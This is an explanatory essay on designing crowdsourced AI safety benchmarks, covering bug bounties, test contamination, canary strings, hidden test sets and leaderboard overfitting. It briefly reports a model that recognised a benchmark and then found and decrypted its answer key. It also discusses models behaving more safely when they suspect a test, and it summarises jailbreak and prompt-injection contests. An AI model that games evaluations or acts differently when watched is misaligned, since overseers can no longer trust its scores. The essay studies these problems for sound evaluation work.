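An earlier bounty on a prototype had 183 active participants, who spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more and found no universal jailbreak. This may not be a stronger result than the demo's. If each participant had the same 1-in-339 chance of finding one as in the demo, there would be a 58% chance that all 183 would fail. The prototype also refused too many harmless questions, but a bounty that pays only for getting past the filters gives participants no reason to report that.

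### Turning reports into items

At DEF CON in 2024, the organisers logged every prompt and response, so participants couldn't make a model look worse by showing only its failures. Some prize competitions now do the same. An organiser who wants to reuse reports as benchmark items needs that full record, including the attempts that found nothing. They also need a pseudonym for each contributor and a description of the harm that contributor was trying to produce.

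The log should also identify the exact model version, its settings and any filters around it. While reviewing reports, the DEF CON panel discovered that it had connected OLMo's filter more permissively than it expected. When the filter flagged a request, the system sent the request to OLMo again with an instruction to refuse, instead of blocking the answer. Many of the reported failures therefore depended on that setup, which later users of the items would need to know.

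The report then needs a scoring rule that works for any reply, including a good one that mentions bleach. Finally, the organiser has to run the same items equally often on every model. If all the items came from successful attacks on A, they would be biased against A, just as Dynabench's items were biased against their target. Drawing equal numbers of items at random from the full logs of A and B would reduce the bias but not remove it, because people revise their prompts in response to the model they are testing.

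### Machine-written reports at curl

curl had run its bounty since 2019, and for years Stenberg considered it a success. Then language models made it easy to write a convincing report without finding anything. In Stenberg (2026), in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, a set of slides for a talk, one example describes a crash in a function that doesn't exist and backs it up with an invented debugging session. By mid-2025 about 20% of submissions were obvious machine-written junk, according to Stenberg (2025), in *Death by a thousand slops*, and he suspected that AI had written some of the others too.

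The project ended the bounty on 1 February 2026 and left HackerOne. It returned to HackerOne in March but no longer paid for reports. Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) describes the end of payments as an effort to discourage automated submissions.

| Period | Reports | Confirmed as vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | about 2 a week | about 5% |
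| Spring 2026, after the bounty ended | about double the 2025 rate | 15–16% |
| November 2026, a single AI scan | 45 at once | 11% |

By spring, invented reports had almost disappeared, but the total kept growing, according to Stenberg (2026), in *High-Quality Chaos*. By October, Stenberg (2026), in *ignore the slop*, found signs of AI in all of the hundreds of reports from the previous few months. About ten reports a day arrived during one stretch of that month, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*. If each took four hours to assess, the work would have occupied five people full time.

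AI models were improving quickly when curl ended cash rewards, so the change in rewards may not explain why the reports got better. Google's experience, however, suggests that money still matters. In October 2026 it stopped accepting reports about its open-source products under a paid programme. *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (Markovic, 2026) reports that this followed a surge of invalid, AI-generated submissions. The people reporting to Google had the same models available as those reporting to curl. Still, the two programmes are very different, and nobody has run a controlled test.

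The scan in the table came from Anthropic, whose scanning service curl had chosen to join. Stenberg (2026) reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the curl team confirmed five of the 45 claimed vulnerabilities, classed 36 as ordinary bugs and found that three were not bugs. The remaining claim was wrong, and following its advice would have created the vulnerability it described. The scanner found many real defects but was poor at judging which were dangerous. In a safety contest, the same weakness would produce many real examples of odd or rude replies that contributors had labelled as serious harm.

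Reports cost far less to produce than to check. Stenberg's slides quote the security company Contrast Security on a scan that cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Reviewing them at half an hour each would cost about $128,000, or 400 times as much. The gap could be even wider for safety items, because running a program can often confirm a software bug, while confirming harm usually takes a person's judgement.

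### Limiting bad reports

An organiser could charge a deposit and return it for valid reports. With a $500 reward and a $20 deposit, someone whose report has a 1% chance of being valid loses about $15 on average, while someone with a 5% chance gains $6. But $20 is a serious obstacle in many places where people speak languages that benchmarks neglect. People would also lose money for disagreeing with the checkers. In Adversarial Nibbler, nearly everyone who reported bias would have lost their deposits.

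Programs can screen contributors by reputation score without charging them. The maintainers of Node.js, a widely used system for running JavaScript, decided to require a minimum score on HackerOne after receiving over 30 reports in a month, as they explain in *New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports*. According to HackerOne's *Signal Requirements*, the score covers the past year, and people below the threshold can still send a few trial reports. First-time contributors need those trial reports to get started.

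Inviting testers gives the organiser more control over how many take part. Anthropic said it made its 2025 safety bounty invitation-only so that it could respond quickly. It looked for experienced testers, which makes sense for finding universal jailbreaks, but the same criterion would exclude most of the people worth asking in a test of household advice in Argentina.

Ending cash rewards removes the motive for mass submissions, but it also favours people who can afford to work for nothing. Some programmes had to end rewards because they lost their funding. The Internet Bug Bounty, a fund that had paid out more than $1.5 million since 2012, paused new submissions in 2026, according to Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*. Node.js then lost its rewards because they came from that fund.

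For a crowdsourced safety benchmark, the best option is probably to give each person a small limit on unreviewed submissions and raise it as the checkers accept their work. This lets newcomers take part while preventing a person with a language model from quickly overwhelming the checkers. The organiser would have to watch for people with several accounts.

curl has also tried asking the public for help. Since 26 October 2026 it has handled reports of low and medium severity in the open, as Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, explains. A benchmark organiser who did this would publish the items before the test had even begun.

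### Confidentiality and legal protection

Participants in OpenAI's biology bounty must sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's security bounty asks researchers not to disclose a fault until Anthropic gives written permission. Anthropic supports their right to publish eventually, but says early disclosure could harm its customers and others. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that disclosure can show attackers flaws before anyone has fixed them. The case for secrecy is strongest for universal jailbreaks in biology, because the same jailbreak may also work on other companies' models.

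Secrecy also protects developers from embarrassment, so a time limit is important. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cut the time the company waits before publishing serious flaws in other organisations' software from 90 days to 30. The company's May bounty rules do not themselves set such a deadline for flaws in Anthropic's systems, but they refer researchers to HackerOne's general guidelines.

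Researchers also need a safe harbour, which is a promise that the developer won't sue them for testing its product. Anthropic offers one to people who follow its security rules and who, in its sole judgement, act in good faith. Those rules exclude jailbreaks and harmful replies from the programme and list a separate address for reporting them, so it isn't clear that the promise covers someone who only tests a chatbot's advice. McGregor and colleagues want independent testers to be protected even where a developer has no reporting programme.

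A non-disclosure agreement can also prevent a tester from contributing the same prompt to a public benchmark. Developers could at least publish the numbers of participants, attempts and successes without revealing the prompts, much as Anthropic did for its 2025 demo.

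## BIG-bench and OpenAI Evals: what happens when test items are public

Non-disclosure agreements in bug bounties keep successful prompts out of public view. BIG-bench and OpenAI Evals instead collected test items in public code repositories, where anyone can copy them, including people who gather training data for AI models. Both mostly test abilities such as reasoning, but the items in a public safety benchmark can be copied in the same way.

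### Two open repositories

BIG-bench, short for the Beyond the Imitation Game benchmark, began in 2021 with an open call led by researchers at Google. Contributors proposed tasks as pull requests, which are suggested changes to a repository that others can discuss before the owner accepts them. By 2022 the benchmark had more than 200 tasks from about 450 authors, ranging from simple arithmetic to measures of social bias. People whose tasks were accepted became co-authors of the paper.

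OpenAI open-sourced Evals when it launched GPT-4 in March 2023. The launch announcement, *GPT-4*, describes Evals as a way to "share and crowdsource benchmarks" covering as many kinds of failure as possible. OpenAI's example was a set of ten logic puzzles that GPT-4 failed. Contributors who followed this example would, as in Dynabench, choose items because the target model failed them, which biases the benchmark against that model.

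In the submission form, OpenAI promised GPT-4 access to "a limited number of contributors" whose work it accepted. GPT-4 had a waiting list for software developers at the time, and the offer probably attracted people who wanted to build products with it. Contributors could use a template instead of writing code, but the woman in Rosario would still have had to format her bleach question as a data file and open a pull request.

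Contributors to OpenAI Evals release their items under the MIT licence, which lets anyone reuse them for almost any purpose, including training. OpenAI also reserves the right to use the data "in future service improvements" and tells contributors that its staff review the items when considering how to improve upcoming models. In its contributor guide, OpenAI asked for items "on which to improve our models going forward". These terms are broad enough to cover training on the items, though they don't prove that OpenAI did so.

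Such terms make sense for a collection of bug reports, because the contributor wants the failure fixed. But once a developer has trained a model on an item, the model's reply to that item is weak evidence of how the model handles other questions.

### How public items reach a model

The simplest way for test items to get into training data is for a web scraper to collect the original repository or any copy of it.

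Reworded copies are harder to spot. Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026) describe accidentally training their model, Soofi S, on test questions in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English*. They had built a dataset of paraphrased training questions from 25 standard benchmarks. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, has no training questions, but its test questions carry the default label "train". The team's software relied on that label, so it added paraphrases of the test questions to the dataset in English and machine-translated German.

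During that phase of training, the model's score on GPQA-Diamond, a subset of the test, rose from 32.3 to 43.4. Nobody noticed anything odd, because the score rose gradually and other scores rose too, including a coding test score that rose by 18.3 points. The team had published its training data, which most developers keep secret, and outsiders found the mistake by reading it. Nobody knows how much of the 11-point gain reflected real improvement.

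Droste and colleagues withdrew their GPQA results. They found that TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, had entered the training data in the same way, although they had not reported a score for it. They now check each dataset against its original publication and search the training data for word sequences that also appear in their tests. The search would miss many paraphrases and translations, so the check against the original publication matters more.

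Discussing an item can also leak it. If a newspaper quotes the lavandina question and a chemist explains the right answer in the article, a model trained on that article learns both, even if no one copied the benchmark.

A developer can also train on the items deliberately, which outsiders can rarely prove. Chatbot Arena raises a related problem with leaderboard data. Finally, developers write their own dangerous requests with good replies and use them for safety training. Some of these requests will resemble public items because the dangers are the same, and it is debatable whether this counts as contamination.

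### Canary strings

BIG-bench's organisers expected their files to be scraped, so they included a canary string, a unique sequence of characters too long to guess. Developers can delete every document that contains the string before they train a model. Anyone can also ask a trained model for the string, and if the model recites it without searching the web, it must have seen it in training.

The filter works only if developers apply it. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) disclosed in a footnote that portions of BIG-bench "were inadvertently mixed into the training set". OpenAI rightly left BIG-bench out of its published results but did not explain how the files got into the training set.

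*Canary Contamination in GPT-4* (2024) summarises a later test of GPT-4-base, the version of the model before chat training. The model reproduced the canary string and, for four of the 19 tasks tested, large portions of the code. One of the four was the set of social-bias measures. The code is stronger evidence of contamination than the string, because the string also appears in blog posts about AI testing, and a model could learn it from those without training on any test items.

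The blog post *Reasons to care about Canary Strings* lists Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 among the other models that have reproduced the string. It also reports that Google chooses to search for the text of benchmark questions instead of filtering by canary strings. The post argues that this method is weaker because Google will miss any benchmark it hasn't thought of. A commenter with direct knowledge of Gemini replied that the method is stronger because it catches copied questions even when the string is missing.

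A search for known questions finds a BIG-bench item pasted into a forum, while a canary filter finds a small benchmark that nobody at Google has heard of. A crowdsourced safety test in Hausa or Argentine Spanish is more likely to need the canary filter. Using both methods would be better, as the commenter agreed and *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine* suggests.

Many later benchmarks include BIG-bench's canary string in their own, so that a single filter can remove them all. Organisers of small benchmarks should do the same. *Excess Separability* (2026) argues that the practice has not spread and cites four widely used tests without a canary: ARC, HellaSwag, MATH and MMLU. But all four came out before the BIG-bench paper, so they are weak evidence of what newer benchmarks do.

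A canary can also help detect a leak of private items. *AgentFairBench* (2026) attaches the same 28-character string to its public repository and to each of its unpublished items. A model that reproduces the string might have learned it from either source, because it is hard to rule out that the model's developers had access to a public repository. A separate string for the private items would avoid the problem.

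### What contamination does to a safety score

Suppose a model would respond unsafely to 200 of a benchmark's 1,000 items, but has learned safe answers to 60% of the items, including 120 of those 200. It fails the other 80, so its reported rate of unsafe responses is 8% instead of 20%. A rival with a true rate of 10% and no contamination looks less safe, although it would respond unsafely half as often to new prompts of the same kind.

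A developer could get the same result with much less training. The developer could run the public test first, identify the 200 items the model fails, and train on only 120 of them, which would bring the failure rate down to 8%.

The 8% failure rate could also reflect a real improvement. Training on the lavandina question may teach the model to warn people about mixing bleach with ammonia too, which would make its users safer. The public score is the same either way, but testing the model on new items can show the difference. A model that has only learned the public items will still fail 20% of new ones, while one that has become more careful in general will fail about 8%. If it fails 14%, about half of the 12-point improvement is real.

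Contamination is harder to condemn in a safety test than in an exam, because a developer who discovers that its model gives out a recipe for chlorine gas should fix it, even if that spoils the test item. But organisers shouldn't assume that the fix extends to other questions, since the adversarial training that Wallace and colleagues tested did not improve results on outside datasets.

The new items should include some harmless questions, such as how much lavandina to use on a stained tablecloth, to catch a model that has learned to refuse anything mentioning lavandina.

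### Comparing public items with new ones

The best-known comparison of this kind tested models on GSM8K, a public set of school mathematics problems, and GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems written to match it. Phi and Mistral models, along with some Llama models, did noticeably worse on the new problems, while GPT, Claude and Gemini models showed little or no drop. OpenAI had deliberately included some of GSM8K's training problems in GPT-4's training data, so a model can train on similar problems and still do about as well on new ones.

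The comparison is fair only if both sets are equally difficult. In a crowdsourced safety benchmark, a second call for items may attract different contributors, who test their drafts on a newer target model. Their items could well be harder, and an uncontaminated model would then seem to have memorised the old ones.

Small sets also give noisy results. With 100 random items in each set, the 12-point gap between 8% and 20% would have a margin of error of about 9.5 percentage points. With 500 items in each, the margin would be about 4 points.

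*Excess Separability* recommends setting aside a random share of the items before publication. These held-back items have the same contributors, target model and checks as the public ones, and setting them aside takes far less work than writing a matching set years later. The organiser then has to keep them out of training data, as AILuminate and FrontierMath try to do with their hidden items.

A random split can still hide contamination if one person wrote many similar items, as happened in Adversarial Nibbler. A model that had learned that person's public prompts might pass near-copies of them in the twin set. Putting all of a contributor's items in the same set would prevent this but make the two sets less alike.

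Even a well-made twin set can't show whether a model is safe outside the benchmark. A model trained heavily on short questions about cleaning products may do well on both sets but still fail users who ask the same things in the middle of a long conversation.

### The order test

*Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) introduces a test for contamination that needs no new items. A language model assigns a probability to each word of a text given the words before it, and the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities measures how likely the whole text is under the model. The tester joins the benchmark's items in their published order, calculates this total, and repeats the calculation with the items shuffled.

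If the model has never seen the file and the order of the items is arbitrary, there is a 1% chance that it will assign the published order a higher probability than all of 99 shuffled versions. A model that has memorised parts of the file will tend to assign the published order a higher probability than shuffled ones, because it has learned which item follows which.

Ranking the published order against a few dozen shuffles can't give very strong evidence, so Oren and colleagues also divided the test items into 50 blocks and shuffled the items within each block. They then tested whether, across the blocks, the published order was more likely than the average shuffled order.

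To try this out, they trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on Wikipedia text mixed with ten test sets. The test detected all seven sets that appeared at least ten times in the training data but none of the three that appeared once. In a further experiment, sets became detectable at about four copies.

The study also tested four public models, including Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, on eight benchmarks and found little evidence of contamination. The clearest exception was Mistral on a set of easy science questions, with a p-value of 0.001, which is borderline given how many tests the study ran.

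*MEGAVERSE* (2023) applied the same test to multilingual benchmarks and flagged every model it examined except the base version of Gemma. Some of these may be false alarms. XQuAD, one of the flagged benchmarks, groups questions about the same passage, and a model might assign that order a higher probability without having been trained on the file. But the Gemma base model showed no such preference, which counts against this explanation.

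Crowdsourced benchmarks have a similar weakness if the organiser publishes items in the order they arrived, because each contributor's items will be next to each other. Oren and colleagues ask benchmark makers to shuffle their items before release and to say that they did.

The order test also needs the model's probabilities for the text, which many commercial services don't provide. It shows only that a file was in the training data, not how much this changed the score.

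*Excess Separability* discusses newer methods that look for traces of individual test items in a model's internal activity. Only one published method has been tested on a fair split. It scored 54 and 52 on items that had appeared only once or twice in training, where guessing would score 50, so outsiders still can't reliably detect light contamination this way.

*Benchmark Contamination* (2026) classifies kinds of contamination by the safeguard that each one defeats. The same approach works for the routes described here:

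| How the item reached the model | Canary filter | Order test | Comparison with new items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scraped copy of the file | Removes it if the string is intact | Detects it after several copies | Detects it if the score changed |
| Paraphrase or discussion | Misses it unless the writer included the string | Misses it | Detects it if the score changed |
| Deliberate training on the items | No help if the developer ignores it | Misses it if the developer shuffles the items | Detects it unless the training generalises |
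| Safety training on similar prompts | No help | Misses it | Shows how far the training generalises |

### Contamination in newer models

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark, and advised other developers to do the same. The benchmark consists of 500 real problems from public software projects, which a model must solve by changing the code so that hidden tests pass. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how GPT-5 questioned three models about each problem for up to 15 turns. Each of the three could reproduce the original programmers' fix or exact details of the problem text for some problems. Gemini 3 Flash did so from a problem's ID number alone.

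OpenAI gave examples of contamination but no count for each model, so readers can't tell how much contamination raised scores. Its other complaint was about flawed problems. Reviewers found serious flaws in 59.4% of 138 problems that an earlier OpenAI model often failed, such as tests that required a function name the problem never mentioned.

These two faults reinforce each other, because a model that has memorized the original fix can supply the required name, while a more capable model that hasn't would have to guess it. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, its reasoning referred to the software version that had introduced the required name. A safety item with a faulty scoring rule could reward memorization in the same way.

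OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement after finding fewer and milder signs of contamination in it. In a later audit, however, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken.

A different check hides part of an item, such as one of the answer options, and asks the model to fill it in. In *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 correctly guessed missing parts much more often in existing benchmarks than in newly generated ones. This suggests memorisation, but some gaps are easy to guess from the pattern of the other options, and the new items were the paper's own.

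### Models that recognise a test

A model may also recognise a public test without having memorised the answers. *LLM subverts evaluation* (2026) quotes Anthropic on two cases in which Claude Opus 4.6, with web access, suspected it was being tested, identified the benchmark, then found and decrypted the answer key. OpenAI recommends password-protecting published test data, which should keep unencrypted copies out of training sets but may not stop a model that can search the web and run code.

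A model could do well on a safety test without having seen the answers if it detected that it was being tested and behaved more carefully than usual. A famous prompt from a public benchmark is a strong clue that it is in a test.

Models can also suspect a test when there isn't one. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* describes what happened when Gemini 3 Pro was asked to edit a newsletter about recent AI news. The model decided the news was fictional, partly because it believed the date in its instructions, 18 November 2025, was in the future. The post also notes that the model can recite BIG-bench's canary string and concludes that Google probably trained it on a broad set of benchmark data. That conclusion seems too strong, since Google filters out benchmark questions by their text and the model could have learned the string from other pages.

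A safety score becomes misleading when the model can tell testers from users, and public test items make that easier. A model that always believed it was being tested would treat both with the same care, so that belief alone would not distort its score. None of these cases shows a model giving safer replies because it recognised a public safety item, but the worry is reasonable.

An organiser can check whether publication has affected results by rewriting public items in the style of ordinary users, with typos and irrelevant details, and running both versions. If the model gives more unsafe replies to the rewritten items, it may have memorised the original wording or recognised the test, or the new wording may be harder to handle. Repeating the comparison on a model released before the benchmark would help rule out the last explanation.

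## AILuminate and FrontierMath: keeping test items hidden

MLCommons keeps secret half of the prompts in its safety benchmark, AILuminate. Epoch AI, a research organisation, withholds from the public nearly all of the problems in its mathematics test, FrontierMath, but OpenAI funded the test and has copies of most of the problems. Hiding items works only if whoever holds them is trustworthy and developers can't work out too much about the items from their models' scores.

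### Who wrote AILuminate

*AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes version 1.0 as the product of an open process. Anyone could join the working group that chose the hazards, though most members were researchers and engineers. The prompts were written by three hired suppliers, in roughly equal shares, and not by the public. MLCommons chose the suppliers by putting out a worldwide call and inviting six organisations to make full proposals.

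The prompts cover 12 hazard categories. Five concern physical harm: violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, and weapons of mass destruction. Another five concern non-physical harm: intellectual property, defamation, non-violent crimes, hate and privacy. The last two, sexual content and specialised advice, are hazards only in some settings. For specialised advice, judges check for a disclaimer but not for accuracy, so wrong medical advice passes if it includes a recommendation to see a doctor.

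Each prompt imitates either a user who asks openly for something harmful or one who knows a few simple tricks, such as claiming to be a safety researcher, and none imitates an expert attacker.

MLCommons divided 24,000 English prompts at random into a practice set and an official set, each with 1,000 prompts per category. Developers can request the practice set, but the official set is confidential. Ghosh and colleagues say only 10% of the practice prompts are public, while MLCommons says on its website that all 12,000 are. MLCommons also has reserve prompts, which it can rotate into the official set to see whether models do worse on unfamiliar items.

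The judge, which combines several language models, is also secret. MLCommons does not name the models because a developer who had the judge could use it to filter a model's replies and get a perfect score without making the model perfectly safe.

### Grades, rules and results

AILuminate compares each model's unsafe response rate with a reference rate. To set the reference, MLCommons takes the two best-scoring open-weight models (models anyone can download and run) with fewer than 15 billion parameters and uses the higher of their rates. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* gives the first grades, for 15 systems from 2024.

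| Grade | Unsafe responses | Systems with this grade |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | At most 0.1% of all responses | None |
| Very Good | At most half the reference rate | 4, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference rate | 8, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro |
| Fair | From 1.5 to 3 times the reference rate | 2, both from Mistral |
| Poor | At least 3 times the reference rate | 1, OLMo |

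Both Mistral models rose to Good when a filter moderated their output. The lack of Excellent grades may be partly due to the judge, which MLCommons tuned to miss few unsafe responses even though that meant flagging many safe ones. If it wrongly flagged 0.2% of safe responses, a perfectly safe model would miss the top grade.

AILuminate's rules bar developers from using techniques that raise the score without making the model correspondingly safer, such as training it to refuse whole topics from the hazard list. A product advertised with a benchmark result must have the same weights, system prompt and safety features as the tested version. MLCommons can publicly correct the record or permanently ban a system, even for an accidental violation. These rules depend partly on developers' declarations, and outsiders would find it hard to prove why a model refuses something.

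According to MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security*, the AILuminate family has since grown to 59,624 test prompts and 109 tested models, with safety tests in English, French and Chinese. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* notes that several leading models were rated Good or Very Good in ordinary use but that every model tested did worse against jailbreaks. MLCommons tested 39 models in an early version of its jailbreak benchmark, and none did as well under attack as on the ordinary safety test.

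In the latest release, *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (October 2026), Maple, Yucel and colleagues gave eight open-weight models 264 harmful requests, first plainly and then disguised by known jailbreaks. The judge applied the standard from version 1.4 of the safety benchmark. The share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, a "resilience gap" of 7.57 percentage points. Three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe responses to the disguised requests, possibly because the jailbreak's style triggered a refusal regardless of the request inside it.

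### Four requirements for a held-out set

The hidden items should come from the same pool as the public ones, as they do in AILuminate, because items written separately may be harder.

There must also be enough of them. Suppose a model's true unsafe response rate is 2% and the hidden set has 1,000 items. The 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.02 × 0.98 / 1,000) ≈ 0.009,

or about 0.9 percentage points either way, so the measured rate will usually fall between 1.1% and 2.9%. That is too wide to separate reliably a 2% model from a 3% model. Halving the margin takes four times as many items. With all 12,000 of AILuminate's official prompts it shrinks to about 0.25 points, but each hazard category has only 1,000. An Excellent grade in one category allows a single unsafe response, and a model with a true rate of 0.3%, three times the limit, would still have a 20% chance of getting it.

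Developers should get few scores from the hidden set, because every score gives away a little about the items.

The last requirement is someone trusted to keep the items secret, which is harder to find for a crowdsourced test than for a commissioned one. MLCommons' contracts stop its suppliers from licensing the same prompts to several customers. A crowdsourced benchmark may have hundreds of contributors, each of whom knows some of the items and may work for a developer or post a prompt online. The organiser can collect more items than it needs and not tell contributors which ones it chose. If contributors test drafts on a commercial model, that model's developer receives the drafts before the organiser does. Having contributors test them on an open-weight model run on the organiser's own computers avoids this.

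Testing also exposes the hidden prompts, because they all pass through the developer's servers when an organiser scores a commercial model over the internet. Ghosh and colleagues list this among the ways their benchmark could fail.

### How scores leak information

Suppose a developer adds a rule that makes its model refuse every question about bleach, and the unsafe response rate on 1,000 hidden items falls from 2.0% to 1.7%. The developer then knows that the model had been failing roughly three hidden items about bleach. With enough such experiments, it could work out which topics the hidden items cover and build a model that avoids those topics.

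Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, studied the problem in machine-learning competitions, where participants submit lists of answers and see a score each time. An attacker can start by submitting lists of random yes-or-no answers. On 1,000 questions, most lists will get about 500 right, but some will get 510 or 520 by luck. The attacker keeps the lucky lists and takes their majority answer to each question. Because each of these lists is right slightly more often than not, the majority answers are much more accurate than any single list. When Zheng (2015), in *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard*, simulated a version of this attack, the score climbed from 50% to 80% within 1,000 submissions, even though the attacker had learned nothing about the subject and would still get 50% on new questions.

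Blum and Hardt's defence, the Ladder, publishes a new score only if it beats the participant's previous best by more than a set step, and rounds the published score to a multiple of that step. With a step of 0.5 points, the developer in the example would still see 2.0% after adding the bleach rule, because the improvement to 1.7% is smaller than the step. If a later version reached 1.4%, the published figure would change to 1.5%.

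This works because the score can change only a limited number of times. If scores run from 0 to 1 and the step is 0.01, the score can improve about 100 times at most, however many versions the participant submits. Under the attack, an ordinary leaderboard's error grows in proportion to √(*k*/*n*), where *k* is the number of submissions and *n* the number of items. The Ladder's error is at most proportional to the cube root of log(*kn*)/*n*. For 4,000 items, going from 10 submissions to 1,000 makes the ordinary leaderboard's error ten times as large but raises the Ladder's bound by about 13%.

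In a simulated attack on 4,000 hidden answers, the ordinary score became badly inflated, while the Ladder score stayed within the range expected from chance. Blum and Hardt also used the Ladder to recalculate the results of a real competition with 1,785 usable submissions, and the ranking hardly changed. This suggests that the Ladder does little to distort rankings, but it doesn't show how well the Ladder protects against overfitting, because the participants had barely overfitted.

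Both tests used a version that adjusts the step size automatically, and Zheng found a way to attack that version. Someone with several accounts can weaken even the fixed-step Ladder, and if every submission comes from a new account, the Ladder protects no better than an ordinary leaderboard. Zheng also calculated that guaranteeing a precision of 0.1 takes about 1,000 items, while 0.01 takes about a million. By the same rule, AILuminate's 12,000 official prompts would guarantee a precision of about 4 percentage points, which is too coarse to rank good models that differ by one or two. These are worst-case figures for a determined attacker, but they suggest that the Ladder alone isn't enough to protect a safety benchmark.

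The Ladder also shows only the best score so far. If an update made a model less safe, the old score would stay up and mislead buyers of the new version. An organiser could use the Ladder for private feedback during development and then score each released version once, on items the developer has never had feedback on.

AILuminate uses a simpler defence: it does not test models on demand. This may become harder to keep up. In February 2026, MLCommons (2026) announced a service that will give developers private benchmarks for official testing and for practice testing to guide their tuning. The announcement sets no limit on practice runs. If practice runs use the official prompts, they will leak information in the way Blum and Hardt describe, so the two kinds of test need separate items.

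### Who holds FrontierMath

FrontierMath shows what can go wrong with the organization that keeps test items hidden. Epoch AI paid mathematicians to write original research-level problems and announced the test in November 2024. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that more than 60 leading mathematicians contributed, and that OpenAI's role in funding the test became public only when the company announced a record score.

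After complaints, Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* set out its terms with OpenAI. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It had access to the problems and their solutions, except for a planned set of 50 for which it would get only the problems. Epoch AI could test any company's model and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

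Many contributors did not know this. According to *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, most contractors believed that the questions and answers would stay fully private and that only Epoch AI would run the test. Epoch AI needed OpenAI's consent to name it publicly, and received it only shortly before the record score. But the contract never prevented Epoch AI from telling contributors that an AI company was paying. Some might have refused to take part or asked for more money if they had known.

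Epoch AI also had a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the problems. Even if OpenAI kept to it, it could still have used the problems to choose between versions of a model, which inflates scores without any training. Its competitors could not do this. An organiser who shares collected attacks with only some developers gives them a similar advantage.

Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about funding and data access before they took part, and to disclose both publicly, but OpenAI kept its access. When Epoch AI published *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, OpenAI had all 290 problems in the three easier tiers and the solutions to 237 of them. It also had 28 of the 48 problems in the hardest tier, with solutions.

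The held-out problems give some idea of whether this access mattered. In the easier tiers, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the others. In the hardest tier, it solved 25% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 55% of the others. Epoch AI found neither difference statistically significant. With only 53 held-out solutions in the easier tiers, the difference there has a margin of error of about 15 points, so it is compatible with either no advantage or a large one. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports an earlier result similar to the hardest-tier one, in which five of the eight problems that GPT-5 Pro solved came from the 20 that OpenAI did not have. These results provide no good evidence that OpenAI's access raised its scores, but with so few held-out problems, an effect could easily go undetected.

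Hiding only the solutions can work for a mathematics benchmark because the problems are hard to solve, although a developer who has the problems could pay mathematicians to solve them. It would be almost useless for a safety benchmark, because anyone who sees the question about mixing bleach and vinegar knows that the model should warn the user. The organiser therefore has to hide the prompts themselves.

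### Comparing the safeguards

| Safeguard | Main benefit | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy for a fixed period | Outsiders can eventually check every item | The organiser needs new items for each round |
| Hashes published in advance | The organiser can't secretly change items after seeing the scores | They do not stop leaks or reveal errors |
| Testing inside secure hardware | The developer never sees the items | It is expensive, and scores still leak information |
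| Separate practice and scoring items | Developers can practise without using up the scoring items | Practice results may not predict the final score |

Security Arena, a competition held in March and April 2026, combined the first and last of these. Participants wrote programs that used a language model either to attack an AI agent or to defend it. In one scenario, the attacker tried to get a forbidden referral code into an assistant's draft replies. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) reports that teams could practise on 10 scenarios, while another 21 stayed hidden for scoring. The organisers ran 93,291 practice battles but only two scoring rounds, totalling 18,422 battles, so teams got plenty of feedback without learning much about the hidden scenarios. The organisers released the scenarios afterwards.

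The organisers wrote separate sets of scenarios for practice and scoring. A team that did worse in the final may have overfitted to the practice set or met harder scenarios. The hidden scenarios varied in difficulty. When the organisers tried them with baseline programs, attackers won over 70% of battles in seven scenarios and under 20% in nine. The 18,422 battles took place on 21 scenarios, so they are much stronger evidence about those scenarios than about agent security in general.

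A hash is a short string that a program calculates from a file, and changing a single character of the file gives a completely different string. If the organiser publishes the hash before testing and the file later, anyone can recalculate the hash to confirm that the file has not changed. Hashing each item separately lets the organiser reveal one disputed item and prove that it was in the original test. Because people can guess short prompts and check their guesses against the hash, the organiser should add a long random string to each item before hashing it.

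Secure hardware encrypts the contents of its memory and can prove which program it is running. The developer loads the model, the organiser loads the items, and ideally only the score comes out. Both sides have to trust the chip's manufacturer, and the largest models need many such chips working together. Somebody also has to read a sample of the replies to check the judge, so the program must send that sample to the organiser and not to the developer. None of this is necessary for an open-weight model, since the organiser can download it and run the test privately.

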